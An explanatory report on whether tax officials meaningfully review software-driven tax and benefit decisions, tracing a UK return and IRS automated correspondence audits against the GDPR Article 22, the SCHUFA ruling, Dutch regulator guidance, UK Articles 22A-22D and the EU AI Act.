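# Meaningful human involvement in automated tax decisions: how to tell whether it exists under real working conditions

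## How tax decisions are automated, and where people are meant to come in

Tax authorities use software to compare returns with other records, choose which ones to check, propose extra tax, set penalties and chase debts. Many promise that an official makes the final decision. That promise means little without meaningful human involvement, which requires a competent person to consider the relevant facts of a case and be able, in law and in practice, to change the outcome before it takes effect. Without such involvement, a decision is solely automated, even if a person formally signs it. The same problem arises with benefits that tax authorities pay, such as child benefit, because the authorities use the same staff, data and methods to administer them.

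### One return, from filing to appeal

Suppose a self-employed plumber in Leeds files an income tax return with HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. She declares her trading profit but leaves out £2,400 of interest on a savings account in Spain.

Software first matches the return against data from third parties. Nathwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a discussion paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, describes Connect, a tool that HMRC developed with the defence company BAE Systems in 2010 for this kind of cross-checking. Some of the data comes from foreign banks. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), HMRC received details of over 11 million financial accounts from 104 jurisdictions that year. Staff could not read that many records one by one, so people instead decide beforehand which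 datasets to join and how close a match has to be. A mismatch is weak evidence by itself, since a foreign account might belong to someone else with the taxpayer's name.

The next step is risk selection, the use of rules or statistical models to choose which returns or claims to check. HMRC deals with around 40 million individuals and 5.7 million businesses, and its staff carried out 306,000 compliance checks in 2025 to 2026, or roughly one for every 150 taxpayers. Officials therefore never see most returns, and those they do see may already have been flagged as suspicious. In law, the decision to open an enquiry into the plumber's return still requires judgement, and Nathwani lists it among the powers that involve discretion.

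If HMRC opens an enquiry, the case passes to a reviewing official, the tax employee who is supposed to check or make the decision that software proposes. Software can search the documents for passages that look relevant. The official should ask the plumber for an explanation, compare it with the bank's record and work out whether the interest was hers and taxable.

The next step is the assessment, the formal decision that fixes how much tax a person owes. In the UK the plumber has already calculated her own tax, so an officer who finds an error ends the enquiry with a closure notice, which must state the officer's opinion on whether the return needs amending. Software can do the arithmetic once someone has settled the facts. HMRC can also correct an arithmetic mistake in a return, which Nathwani treats as a mechanical task. The same section of the tax statute also covers amending a return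 because an officer has reason to believe that an entry is wrong, which is not mechanical.

Late-filing penalties also depend partly on calculation and partly on judgement. Had the plumber filed late, she would have owed £100 at once. After three months the charge grows by £10 a day for up to 90 days, and after six months HMRC adds the higher of £300 and 5% of the tax due. A computer can apply those rules using only the dates and the tax due. After twelve months the percentage depends on whether the taxpayer deliberately withheld information, and HMRC has discretion over any reduction for owning up, so somebody has to look at what the person did and why.

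At the collection stage, models help predict which debts are at risk, according to an HMRC official quoted in *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK* (Wall, 2026), an article on Microsoft's website. HMRC also buys data from credit reference agencies, which helped it tailor messages to about 1.6 million people about advance payments of income tax. Taxpayers who meet set criteria can arrange online to pay in instalments. Decisions about people who do not pay are harder. HMRC is restarting the direct recovery of debts from bank accounts, a power it aims at people who can pay but refuse to. Before HMRC takes money from the plumber's account, an official should find out whether she is unable to pay or refusing to.

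She can also appeal. An official who did not make the original decision should then review the case afresh, and a tribunal may do so later. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the US federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is bringing AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of tasks) into its Office of Appeals, its legal office and the service that helps taxpayers in difficulty. The agents will summarise cases and search files. An appeal can correct a bad decision, but only for a taxpayer who brings one, and often after the decision has begun to cause trouble.

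### Fixed rules, statistical models and generative AI

The plumber's case involves different kinds of software, and a reviewing official has a different job with each.

Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer has written in advance. For example, the £100 late-filing penalty applies if the deadline has passed and no return has arrived. An official can check the result by reading the rule and looking at the filing date. The result may still be unfair, for instance if the taxpayer was in hospital, but the official can see exactly how it came about.

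Statistical models work from patterns in past cases. A model might give the plumber's return a high risk score because earlier returns with similar features were often wrong. The score is a reason to check her return, but it does not establish that she owes anything. With some machine learning models, which derive their own patterns from data, even the programmers cannot readily say why a particular return scored highly. Nathwani points out that an official who has to justify such a result can only reconstruct a likely reason afterwards, so the explanation the taxpayer receives is the official's guess at the model's logic. The official can avoid this by setting the score aside and deciding the tax question on the evidence, but that takes more work than accepting the score.

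Generative AI produces new text, such as a summary of a case file or a draft letter. HMRC is trialling and starting to adopt Microsoft's assistant Copilot to help caseworkers summarise information faster. A summary can shape the outcome as much as a risk score can, even though it looks less like a decision. Suppose the plumber has written to explain that the Spanish account is really her mother's, and the summary leaves the letter out. Even a conscientious official will not consider her explanation if they read only the summary.

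A fluent letter gives the impression that its sender has thought about the case. Some businesses that had claimed tax relief for research and development (R&D) could not tell from HMRC's letters whether a person or AI had written them. HMRC said that its R&D compliance team did not use generative AI on claims and had no approval to use it for taxpayer letters. *HMRC’s plans for AI*, from the Scottish chartered accountants' institute ICAS, also relays unproven press suggestions that individual caseworkers may have used it without permission. A tribunal nevertheless found that HMRC had not been transparent enough about whether it used AI in this work, as Linklaters' *UK’s HMRC ordered to provide details regarding use of AI* recounts.

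Nathwani calls a decision automated if technology makes any part of it without human intervention, even when an official reviews the output later. By that broad definition, the plumber's whole case is automated. Whether any step is *solely* automated depends on what the official does.

### How widely tax authorities use these tools

In 2016, 9% of tax administrations reported using AI. By 2023, 69% did and another 24% were putting it in place, according to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries and runs a forum of more than 50 tax authorities. Its *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) reports that members use AI most to detect fraud and evasion, and that risk assessment is another large use. These surveys count authorities that have any AI at all, so a country with only a website chatbot can count the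 same as one with a model that selects people for investigation. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026), a set of OECD slides, lists helping officials make administrative decisions as a separate use.

As recently as 2024, Nathwani wrote that AI was not yet widespread in UK tax decision-making. In 2025 to 2026, HMRC issued 28,000 Copilot licences, and Wall reports that it may extend the rollout to 50,000 staff. HMRC credits AI and advanced analytics with protecting or recovering £10 billion of tax that year, compared with £50.2 billion from all its compliance work. The £10 billion figure doesn't separate AI from other kinds of analysis. It also measures money, so it doesn't show how many decisions followed a machine's suggestion or how closely anyone checked them.

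Two contracts from 2026 will expand the software's role in daily casework. In May, HMRC gave the British data company Quantexa a £175 million contract to link and analyse information it holds in separate systems (Bloomberg Tax, *HMRC Gives Quantexa £175 Million for Tax System, AI Upgrades*, 2026). On October 15, the American software company Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement with HMRC worth up to £2 billion over up to 15 years. Salesforce's AI agents will handle routine administration for caseworkers, sort incoming queries and send complex cases to specialists. Quantexa's tools will show caseworkers risk scores in real time. HMRC planned to move inheritance tax onto the new system first, according to *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services* (Ingham, 2026).

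The IRS workforce fell from about 100,000 to 75,000 in 2025, the year in which it turned to AI agents. HMRC, by contrast, is hiring and plans to add 5,500 compliance officers by 2030. It could use them to spend more time on each case or to take on more cases.

Salesforce, the supplier of a system that HMRC has yet to put into full use, promises that oversight by trained HMRC staff "remains integral to every taxpayer decision". HMRC says that "final decisions are always made by experienced, trained caseworkers", while Dave Johnson, a senior HMRC leader whom Wall interviewed, said that a human with tax expertise would review and sign off any decision. Making a decision is different from signing one off, because the person making it starts from the facts of the case, whereas the person signing it off may start from an answer already on the screen. HMRC's assurance also concerns AI, but a late-filing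 penalty can be issued without AI and without anyone looking at it.

### Nominal review and quasi-automation

In a nominal review, the review formally takes place but the official does not examine the case. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because the official may have too little time, no access to the evidence, or no real power to reject the software's result. Automation bias is a separate problem. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and it can lead an official who spends time on the file to trust the software too much.

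A system that relies entirely on nominal reviews fits what Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls "quasi-automation", meaning that it would be completely automated except that it includes people as a basic rubber stamp. One of Wagner's examples is border control, where software analyses airline passenger records and suggests whom the police should search. Officers are free to ignore a suggestion, but Wagner argues that they will tend to follow it, partly because they have so little time. According to the EU border agency Frontex, a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

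The 12 seconds describe ordinary border checks, and Wagner infers from them that guards would not get much longer to consider a computer's suggestion. The belief that officers rarely ignore a lead rests partly on conversations with people who know the field. The example therefore makes quasi-automation at borders plausible but doesn't measure how common it is, and tax officials often have far more time than border guards. The legal consequence still carries over to tax, because rules that protect people from purely automated decisions may not apply once a person is formally involved. An authority could therefore avoid those rules by having an official rubber-stamp the software's decisions, and the official can then be held responsible for a decision that the software in effect made.

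Australia shows how human oversight in practice can start to fall short of the formal policy. The Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in operation in May 2024, and it formally keeps human oversight for decisions that go against a taxpayer. Yet *Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025) reports that the office has acknowledged its staff are becoming less able to explain what the models produce. This does not prove that the reviews are nominal, since an official may be able to check a tax bill without understanding the model that flagged it, but it does make it harder for staff to notice when a model has gone wrong. Such errors can do serious harm, as families found when HMRC wrongly suspended their child benefit and, on a much larger scale, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

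Good and bad reviews leave similar records, which makes it hard to judge a tax authority from outside. Suppose two officials each handle a case like the plumber's. One compares the bank's record with the plumber's letter, concludes that the account is the plumber's and approves the extra tax. The other approves the proposed figure without opening either document. Both files now contain a name, a date and an approval, and the amount may be correct in both. A signature, job title or process chart shows that a person was present, but an outside assessor needs other evidence to tell whether that person examined the case.

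## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Data protection law supplies the main standard for judging that evidence. In the EU, the standard is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with its own rules in 2026. None of these rules sets a minimum review time or lists the documents an official must open, so regulators and courts have had to work out what counts as meaningful involvement. Tax courts separately consider whether an official validly made a decision under tax law.

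### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a computer makes a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A tax assessment has a legal effect because it creates a debt. The article protects individuals, so it would cover a self-employed plumber but not a company.

Although the text describes a right, it works as a ban, so an authority breaks it by setting up the process, whether or not anyone objects. The exceptions for contracts and explicit consent rarely fit taxation, so a tax authority usually has to rely on the remaining one, a national law that allows the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards for the people affected. Without such a law, the authority needs a person who really takes part in the decision.

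In guidelines finalised in February 2018, European data protection regulators said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that its oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection regulator, quotes both phrases and builds on them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

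An official who approves extra tax without opening the taxpayer's letter fails this test, even if the amount is right. So does an official who reads the whole file but has no power to reject the software's figure.

### SCHUFA and scores that others follow

Human involvement can also be meaningless when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

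On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit agency's production of a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give credit. Otherwise the agency would fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the lender would usually lack the information to explain the score. In a 2024 letter of advice about tax returns, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) read the ruling as covering a score that a bank almost always follows, because the score then in effect decides the outcome.

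The court did not consider cases where the software and the official belong to the same authority, as they normally do in taxation. Its reasoning is still relevant because the court looked past the formal decision-maker to whatever determined the outcome. If an official approves nearly every proposal just because it is on the screen, it is hard to see why that official's involvement should count for more than the lender's in SCHUFA. However, the court set no limit on how often an official may agree with the software, and an official who checks every case carefully will also agree with an accurate model most of the time.

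Tax risk scores also tend to have milder consequences than credit scores. A high tax risk score usually leads only to a check, whereas SCHUFA's score led a lender to refuse a loan.

### Selecting a Dutch tax return for a check

The Dutch regulator examined that difference in October 2024, after the junior minister for taxation asked whether the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, needed new legislation for the way it handled returns. The Belastingdienst's software checks every income tax return against a set of selection rules and automatically issues an assessment if none are triggered. A return that triggers one or more rules can first go to an employee for a manual check.

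Many of the rules rest on assumptions about groups, for instance that first-time home owners often make mistakes. Applying such an assumption to an individual is profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated evaluation of personal aspects, such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Whether a rule counts as profiling depends on its purpose. Selecting everyone who reports more than a certain amount is profiling if the reason is that such returns are often wrong, but not if the reason is that a different statutory rate applies above that amount. Software that marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99% of applicants as low-risk.

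The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that selecting a return is a "decision" in the broad sense of Article 22, but that it normally affects the taxpayer too little to trigger the article's ban. It regarded these effects as ordinary burdens: answering extra questions, waiting longer for an assessment, undergoing a full audit of a trader's books, and facing a higher chance that someone will discover a mistake.

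Lasting or repeated effects can change that conclusion, for example if selection in one year led to a full check every year afterwards, or if the administration automatically shared its list of risky taxpayers with other agencies. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the regulator's follow-up to the tax administration, gives the example of chronically ill or disabled people with high care costs and fairly low incomes, whom the rules might select again and again. In its original advice, the regulator also warned that if the computer in effect chooses whom to visit at home, and the official does not know how the selection rule works, the visit results from a solely automated decision and is unlawful without specific legislation.

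The regulator therefore attached conditions to risk selection. The administration must check a rule for discrimination before using it and periodically afterwards, and taxpayers must be able to find out about the selection. A person must also be meaningfully involved before the selection has any significant consequences.

Fatma Çapkurt, writing in a Dutch law journal in April 2025, objected that these conditions are hard to reconcile with Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision is solely automated. Two junior ministers replied in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister en Staatssecretaris* (Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken, 2025), answers to parliamentary questions. They accepted that the conditions did not fit Article 22 perfectly and explained that the regulator had written them for situations outside the ban. The condition about human involvement is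 therefore both a requirement for the administration to meet and the reason the ban does not apply.

### Why Dutch law allows automatic assessments

Dutch law permits assessments that no person has seen, although Article 22 of the GDPR seems to forbid them. Article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets public bodies automate decisions that do not rest on profiling. The government originally reasoned that human involvement adds nothing when the law leaves an official little or no discretion. It gave the examples of awarding child benefit and adjusting student finance after a parent's income changes.

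If the law fixes the amount for each child, an official cannot choose a different amount, so requiring someone to sign every award would mostly produce reviews in name only. This argument is stronger for the calculation than for the facts behind it, since an official who cannot change the rate could still notice that the record shows the wrong number of children.

For tax returns there is a further difficulty, because profiling has already sorted the returns by the time the software issues an assessment. The regulator's answer was to treat the sorting and the assessment as separate decisions:

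- The decision not to check a return rests on profiling, but it has no significant effect, because the software then simply follows the return.
- The assessment has a legal effect, but it rests on figures from the taxpayer, an employer or a bank, and not on a prediction about the taxpayer.

By the same logic, the exception would not apply if the software used a prediction to increase someone's declared income, because the profile would then help to determine the tax.

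The regulator also found Article 40 defective because the GDPR requires the legislation itself to contain safeguards, while the Dutch act tells each public body to devise its own. In the regulator's view, that part of the act has no force under EU law, so the safeguards must come from other legislation. It considered the General Administrative Law Act, which requires public bodies to give reasons and lets people challenge decisions, sufficient for ordinary assessments. An authority may set a sum of money without first hearing the taxpayer only if a later objection can completely undo the harm from a mistake.

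As a result, even a lawful automatic process has to send some cases to a person. One example is a surprising or relatively large bill that is due soon and could force the taxpayer into irreversible steps. Another is a case where the administration may hold relevant information that the software cannot consider, including information that would help the taxpayer.

### The assumption behind the manual check

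The regulator concluded that Article 22 does not in principle apply to assessments of returns that go to an employee, because there is meaningful human involvement. The employee at least checks whether the assumption behind the selection rule holds for this taxpayer. For example, if a rule selected a first-time home owner, the employee would check whether that owner had actually made a mistake.

That describes how a check should work. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said early in its advice that it had not investigated, and so had not established how far anything unlawful was happening in practice. It relied on the tax administration's own description of the process. It also made an exception for cases where the employee does not know precisely how the selection rule works. The advice therefore supports only the conditional claim that if the manual check is meaningful, the assessment is not solely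 automated, and an authority cannot use it as evidence that its checks are meaningful.

In July 2025, the junior ministers told parliament that "as far as we know", any consequences of risk selection followed only after meaningful human involvement. Van Nispen and colleagues record that, in the same set of answers, the ministers admitted that what makes involvement meaningful was not yet settled. This makes it hard to be confident that reviews across government meet the standard.

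According to an August 2025 letter from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the tax administration reported having more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest dating from 1994 or 1995. It reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and for a small number it did not know. The regulator told the administration to find out whether the reported involvement was meaningful, and to examine whether the remaining tools made automatic decisions with significant effects. The administration had completed a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis the GDPR normally requires for this kind of processing, for fewer than 10% of the tools.

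The tax administration delivered a plan for testing its tools on time, on December 1, 2025, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). The regulator then reviewed the period from 2024 to mid-2026 in a report, which the government sent to parliament on November 11, 2026 (1848.nl, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst*, 2026). The tax administration fell short on ten of the twelve points examined. In particular, Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that it could not demonstrate that meaningful human involvement took place. A spokesperson said it would take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

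This finding concerns a lack of evidence that the reviews are real. The GDPR makes an organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complies, so a tax authority that cannot produce such evidence has a legal problem even if its reviews are good. Many of the employees may examine their cases thoroughly, and the regulator did not show otherwise.

### The Dutch guidance on human intervention

The regulator had meanwhile tried to make the standard more concrete. In July 2025, after a public consultation, it published guidance for organisations that use algorithms to make decisions. The announcement of the final version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists four groups of questions, on people, technology and design, process, and governance. The March consultation draft has the same structure and shows what kind of question each group contains.

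The questions about people concern what a reviewer knows and may take into account. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person has a protected address. A reviewer can catch both, but only with access to the relevant information and permission to act on it. In the draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider additional factors.

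Technology and design cover how software presents a case. For example, a risk score shown in red may suggest fraud before the reviewer has looked at any evidence.

Process covers when the reviewer becomes involved, along with the reviewer's workload, authority and support. A reviewer who receives a finished outcome generally has less influence than one who draws a conclusion from the underlying data, although careful analysis at a late stage can still be meaningful. The draft also distinguishes formal authority from the ability to use it, since a reviewer may be allowed to reject a result but have no instructions for changing it in the system.

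Under governance, the organisation keeps responsibility for the outcome and does not leave it all to the individual reviewer. It needs a written policy, training, testing and monitoring.

The regulator described the draft as a tool and not a checklist, because some of its questions won't suit every process. A tax authority therefore can't prove compliance by answering yes to most of them. One serious defect, such as a reviewer having no power to change the outcome, could outweigh many good answers.

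In its August 2025 letter, the regulator applied the guidance to tax employees. They need the competence to decide and all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the taxpayer can add. They must also be able and willing to go against the algorithm when necessary. The letter required less technical knowledge than the 2024 advice. Employees must understand at least in outline how the tool selected a return, whereas the advice had referred to the "precise" working of the rule. The newer standard is more realistic for staff who deal with several tools, and it still excludes an employee who has no idea why a return is on the screen.

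According to the letter, an administration also cannot justify automated profiling merely by offering human intervention after the decision. An objection procedure may be a necessary safeguard, but it does not involve a person in the original decision.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK uses a similar test with different consequences. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. An official's review therefore needs closer scrutiny when it starts from a risk profile than when it starts from a simple calculation, although profiling does not by itself make a decision solely automated.

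The UK no longer bans most solely automated decisions. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. HMRC could issue a late-filing penalty without an official's involvement, as long as it provided these safeguards. If HMRC claimed that an official had taken part but the review turned out to be nominal, the penalty would not be unlawful for that reason alone, but HMRC would have owed the taxpayer the safeguards from the start.

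Article 22B is stricter about sensitive information, including health data. If a taxpayer explained that she had filed late because she was in hospital, HMRC would need her explicit consent to let software make a significant decision using her medical evidence. Without that consent, it would need both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest in using the data.

Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could change the legal status of a review even if the official does nothing differently, so an assessor needs to check for them.

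The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, has long held that reviewers must weigh a system's recommendation, should not apply it routinely, and must have the authority to depart from it. In 2026 the ICO has been revising its guidance to fit the new articles, beginning with a draft for consultation. Because a draft can change, an assessor should treat the new guidance as provisional unless the ICO has marked the version in use as final. The four articles are binding whether or not the guidance is final.

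### Where the EU AI Act covers tax and benefits

The EU's AI Act, which does not apply in the UK, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. AI that helps a tax authority stop a family's means-tested child benefit would probably count as high-risk. A benefit that every family receives is less clearly covered, because it might not count as "essential".

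Ordinary tax assessment is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act's introductory text adds that systems used by tax and customs authorities for administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems, which have their own high-risk category. A tool used in criminal tax investigations could be high-risk if it is an AI system and performs one of the listed law enforcement tasks. This could apply to some of the selection tools that the Dutch regulator counted, because the Dutch fiscal investigation service uses them. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, even if it produces thousands of penalties.

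Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand the output, remain alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Authorities that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These duties concern oversight of the system and do not necessarily require a person to take part in each decision. A benefits office could therefore comply with the AI Act and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR.

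The Act's original start date for these duties was August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make high-risk systems that were already in use comply. The GDPR applies regardless of these dates.

### Time and workload

The texts differ most visibly in how they deal with an official who has the right powers but too many cases.

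| Text | What it requires of the person | Time and workload |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough involvement that the decision is not solely automated | No mention |
| European guidelines, 2018 | Authority, competence and consideration of all relevant data | No minimum time |
| SCHUFA ruling, 2023 | No test for reviewers, but a score can be the decision if others draw strongly on it | No mention |
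| Dutch advice, 2024 | Knowledge of the selection rule and a check that its assumption fits the case | Discusses the taxpayer's time, not the official's |
| Dutch guidance and letter, 2025 | Relevant data, competence and readiness to contradict the software | Time pressure can make involvement less than meaningful |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | No mention |
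| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support for overseers of high-risk systems | No minimum time |

Only the Dutch regulator's 2025 documents make time pressure an explicit part of the test. In its letter to the tax administration, the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hinders the employee.

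Under the other texts, the time an official spends still matters as evidence. If an official approves a tax assessment 90 seconds after opening a 40-page file, an assessor could argue under the European guidelines that the official cannot have considered all the relevant data. The tax authority might answer that only two pages were relevant, or that the official had studied the case the day before. To settle this, the assessor would have to know what the official did at each stage of the case.

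## Tracing a case to find the point where a person decides

A tax authority usually describes human involvement in general terms, such as by saying that a caseworker makes every final decision. That may be true of only some cases. An assessor can find out by following individual cases from start to finish and checking whether a person considered the facts before each step that affected the taxpayer.

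### How to trace a case

1. List every outcome in date order. An outcome is anything that changes what the taxpayer pays, receives or has to do, including steps that look like administration, such as holding back a refund or starting a deadline.
2. Write down what triggers each outcome. It could be an official's action, a result from the software, or simply the arrival of a date.
3. Find out who can stop the outcome, and until when. That person has to learn about the case in time, since a manager can't cancel a letter that nobody has mentioned.
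4. Ask what happens if nobody acts.

The fourth step, usually the most informative, is to ask what would happen to a proposed tax bill if every reviewing official stayed at home for a month. If the bill would go out anyway, no person decides it. If it would wait in a queue until someone approved it, the process at least needs a person, although the approval might still be nominal.

The assessor should trace at least one case for each route through the system: a taxpayer who replied on time, one who replied late, one who never replied, and a return that the software did not select. Comparing the staff manual with each case's dated event log also helps, because the manual only describes what should happen.

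### How the IRS audits people by post

The IRS publishes enough of its staff manual for an outsider to trace its correspondence audits, in which the agency asks a taxpayer by mail for proof of something on the return. Many of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the income of people in low-paid work and can produce a refund even if they owe no tax. Others concern health insurance credits, charitable deductions or people who have not filed a return.

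Software called Automated Correspondence Exam (ACE) has run many of the audits since 2007. Under the IRS's *4.19.20 Automated Correspondence Exam (ACE) Processing Overview* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, ACE opens a case, moves it along and closes it without a tax examiner, unless the taxpayer replies or an automatic check diverts the case to staff. Another part of the IRS manual, *4.19.13 General Case Development and Resolution* (2026), sets the waiting times between letters.

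For someone who has claimed the EITC and is waiting for a refund, an audit without a reply typically runs like this:

- Automated rules select the return, and ACE opens a case. The taxpayer receives a letter that asks for documents and gives notice that the refund will be late.
- On day 42, ACE sends a report that recalculates the tax and proposes a change.
- On day 105, ACE issues a statutory notice of deficiency, the formal notice that the IRS must send before it can charge the extra tax. The taxpayer generally has 90 days to challenge it in the US Tax Court.
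- About 105 days after that, ACE closes the case, seven months after the first letter.

A coordinator oversees the programs, a coordinator or clerk runs the closing step, and print centre staff post letters, but none of them has to consider whether the taxpayer qualifies for the credit. When ACE closes a case, it adds a default of one-tenth of an hour to the examination time, so the records can show six minutes of examination for a case that no examiner has opened.

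### How a case reaches a person

Before the main steps, ACE checks the taxpayer's account for conditions that need an employee's attention. The IRS blacks out the list of conditions in the public version of the manual, and its analysts can change them at any time, so an outsider cannot tell which cases ACE diverts to employees. In some of these cases, employees prepare the letter themselves, while in others ACE drafts the report and an employee must check it before it goes out.

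An employee therefore looks at some cases in which the taxpayer never replies. But the employee has no documents from the taxpayer and may only need to fix a problem with the account or the report before returning the case to ACE.

A written reply has a bigger effect because staff then take the case out of the automatic queue and assign it to an examiner, who must research the account, consider the documents and record the reasons for the result in working papers. IRS rules don't require these papers when ACE handles a case alone, and certain penalties need a supervisor's approval only if the taxpayer replies. If the audit is still open after the examiner has dealt with the reply, the case can usually go back to ACE, which resumes the countdown.

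The date of the reply also matters, because staff can cancel a statutory notice that ACE has scheduled only until the file goes to the print centre. After that, the IRS treats the notice as posted, even if it carries a future date. Staff hold any reply until that date and must deal with it within five days. A taxpayer can therefore receive the formal notice even though the IRS already has the proof that might have prevented it.

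A phone call does less than a letter. In a response included in *MSP #08*, the IRS explained that a call alone does not lead it to assign an employee to the case. *MSP #08* comes from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress on the agency's most serious problems (MSPs). Whoever answers the call can see the case history and give advice, but the taxpayer still has to send documents.

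The IRS has also reduced its checks on ACE. Until July 2025, it required weekly reviews of ACE cases, but the manual now requires reviews of random samples when the IRS releases new software or functions. Reviewers look at the letters, the tax calculation and the explanations. These reviews could reveal a faulty template, but they do not bring a person into any case outside the sample.

### The National Taxpayer Advocate's criticism

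The National Taxpayer Advocate has objected to this design for more than a decade. In *Are IRS Correspondence Audits Really Less Burdensome for Taxpayers?*, a Taxpayer Advocate Service blog post about audits in fiscal 2011, the advocate at the time warned that if taxpayers could not get themselves into the automated process, "no tax examiner will ever look at the case". The IRS has confirmed that no examiner is involved when a taxpayer fails to reply.

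The advocate's main concern is that a taxpayer's silence is weak evidence that a claim is wrong. In a survey of people whom the IRS had audited over the EITC, more than a quarter did not understand that the letter meant they were being audited, and about half did not know what they needed to do. Others never receive the letter because they have moved. According to IRS figures in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #09*, 47% of the correspondence audits that began in fiscal 2021 either got no response or involved undeliverable mail.

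The advocate asked the IRS to make at least one personal attempt to reach these people. The IRS refused, because examiners would have to take the cases out of the automated process and have less time for taxpayers who had replied. It added that it had no phone numbers for people who had not responded, and that most Americans do not answer calls from unknown numbers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service pointed out that the main tax return form has had a space for a phone number since 1998 and for an email address since the 2019 form.

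An examiner with no documents from the taxpayer would still have other evidence, although the IRS could also plausibly argue that the examiner would usually reach the same result as the software. The IRS manual directs examiners to sources such as records from other tax years and the Social Security application that names a child's parents. These might support a claim, or at least give the examiner a reason to try another address.

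Nobody has measured how many unanswered audits would end differently if a person examined them. But selection for an audit is far from proof of an error. Of 165,611 closed audits of 2018 returns that the IRS had selected because of the EITC, 28,277, or about one in six, ended with no change, according to a former National Taxpayer Advocate writing on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing. That count probably misses some eligible people who never replied, because an unanswered audit normally ends with the taxpayer losing the credit.

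A reply doesn't guarantee a good review either. The Taxpayer Advocate Service studied a sample of Tax Court cases in which the IRS had denied the EITC after a correspondence audit and then conceded in full. The taxpayers had contacted the IRS an average of five times during the audit. Most eventually supplied documents that IRS lawyers or appeals officers accepted, and in a fifth of those cases the auditors had earlier rejected the documents. The sample contains only cases that the IRS conceded, so it can't show how often examiners make mistakes.

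The IRS agreed to study response rates among people on low incomes. A joint review of sample cases in 2023 found that 40% of the taxpayers had not responded, but it did not establish why. The advocate's staff complained that the review only confirmed what they already knew.

The 2026 manual still makes an examiner's involvement in a correspondence audit depend mainly on whether the taxpayer replies. None of the 11 objectives in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is specifically about these audits. Taxpayers who want to ask what a letter means may also struggle to get through by phone. During the 2026 filing season, employees answered only 34% of calls to the group of phone lines that includes compliance.

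### Different treatment within one process

IRS examiners generally consider evidence when taxpayers send it, but an assessor could not infer from this how the IRS decides the cases of taxpayers who send none. Income also affects whether a person handles a taxpayer's case. In fiscal 2019, the IRS conducted 92% of its audits of people with incomes below $50,000 by post. Procedurally Taxing notes that better-off taxpayers are more likely to be audited by a single named auditor. Field auditors can also use outside sources to find someone who has moved.

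The ICO found a similar divide in recruitment when it reported in 2026 on employers that use software to score job applicants. Most regarded their tools as decision support, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

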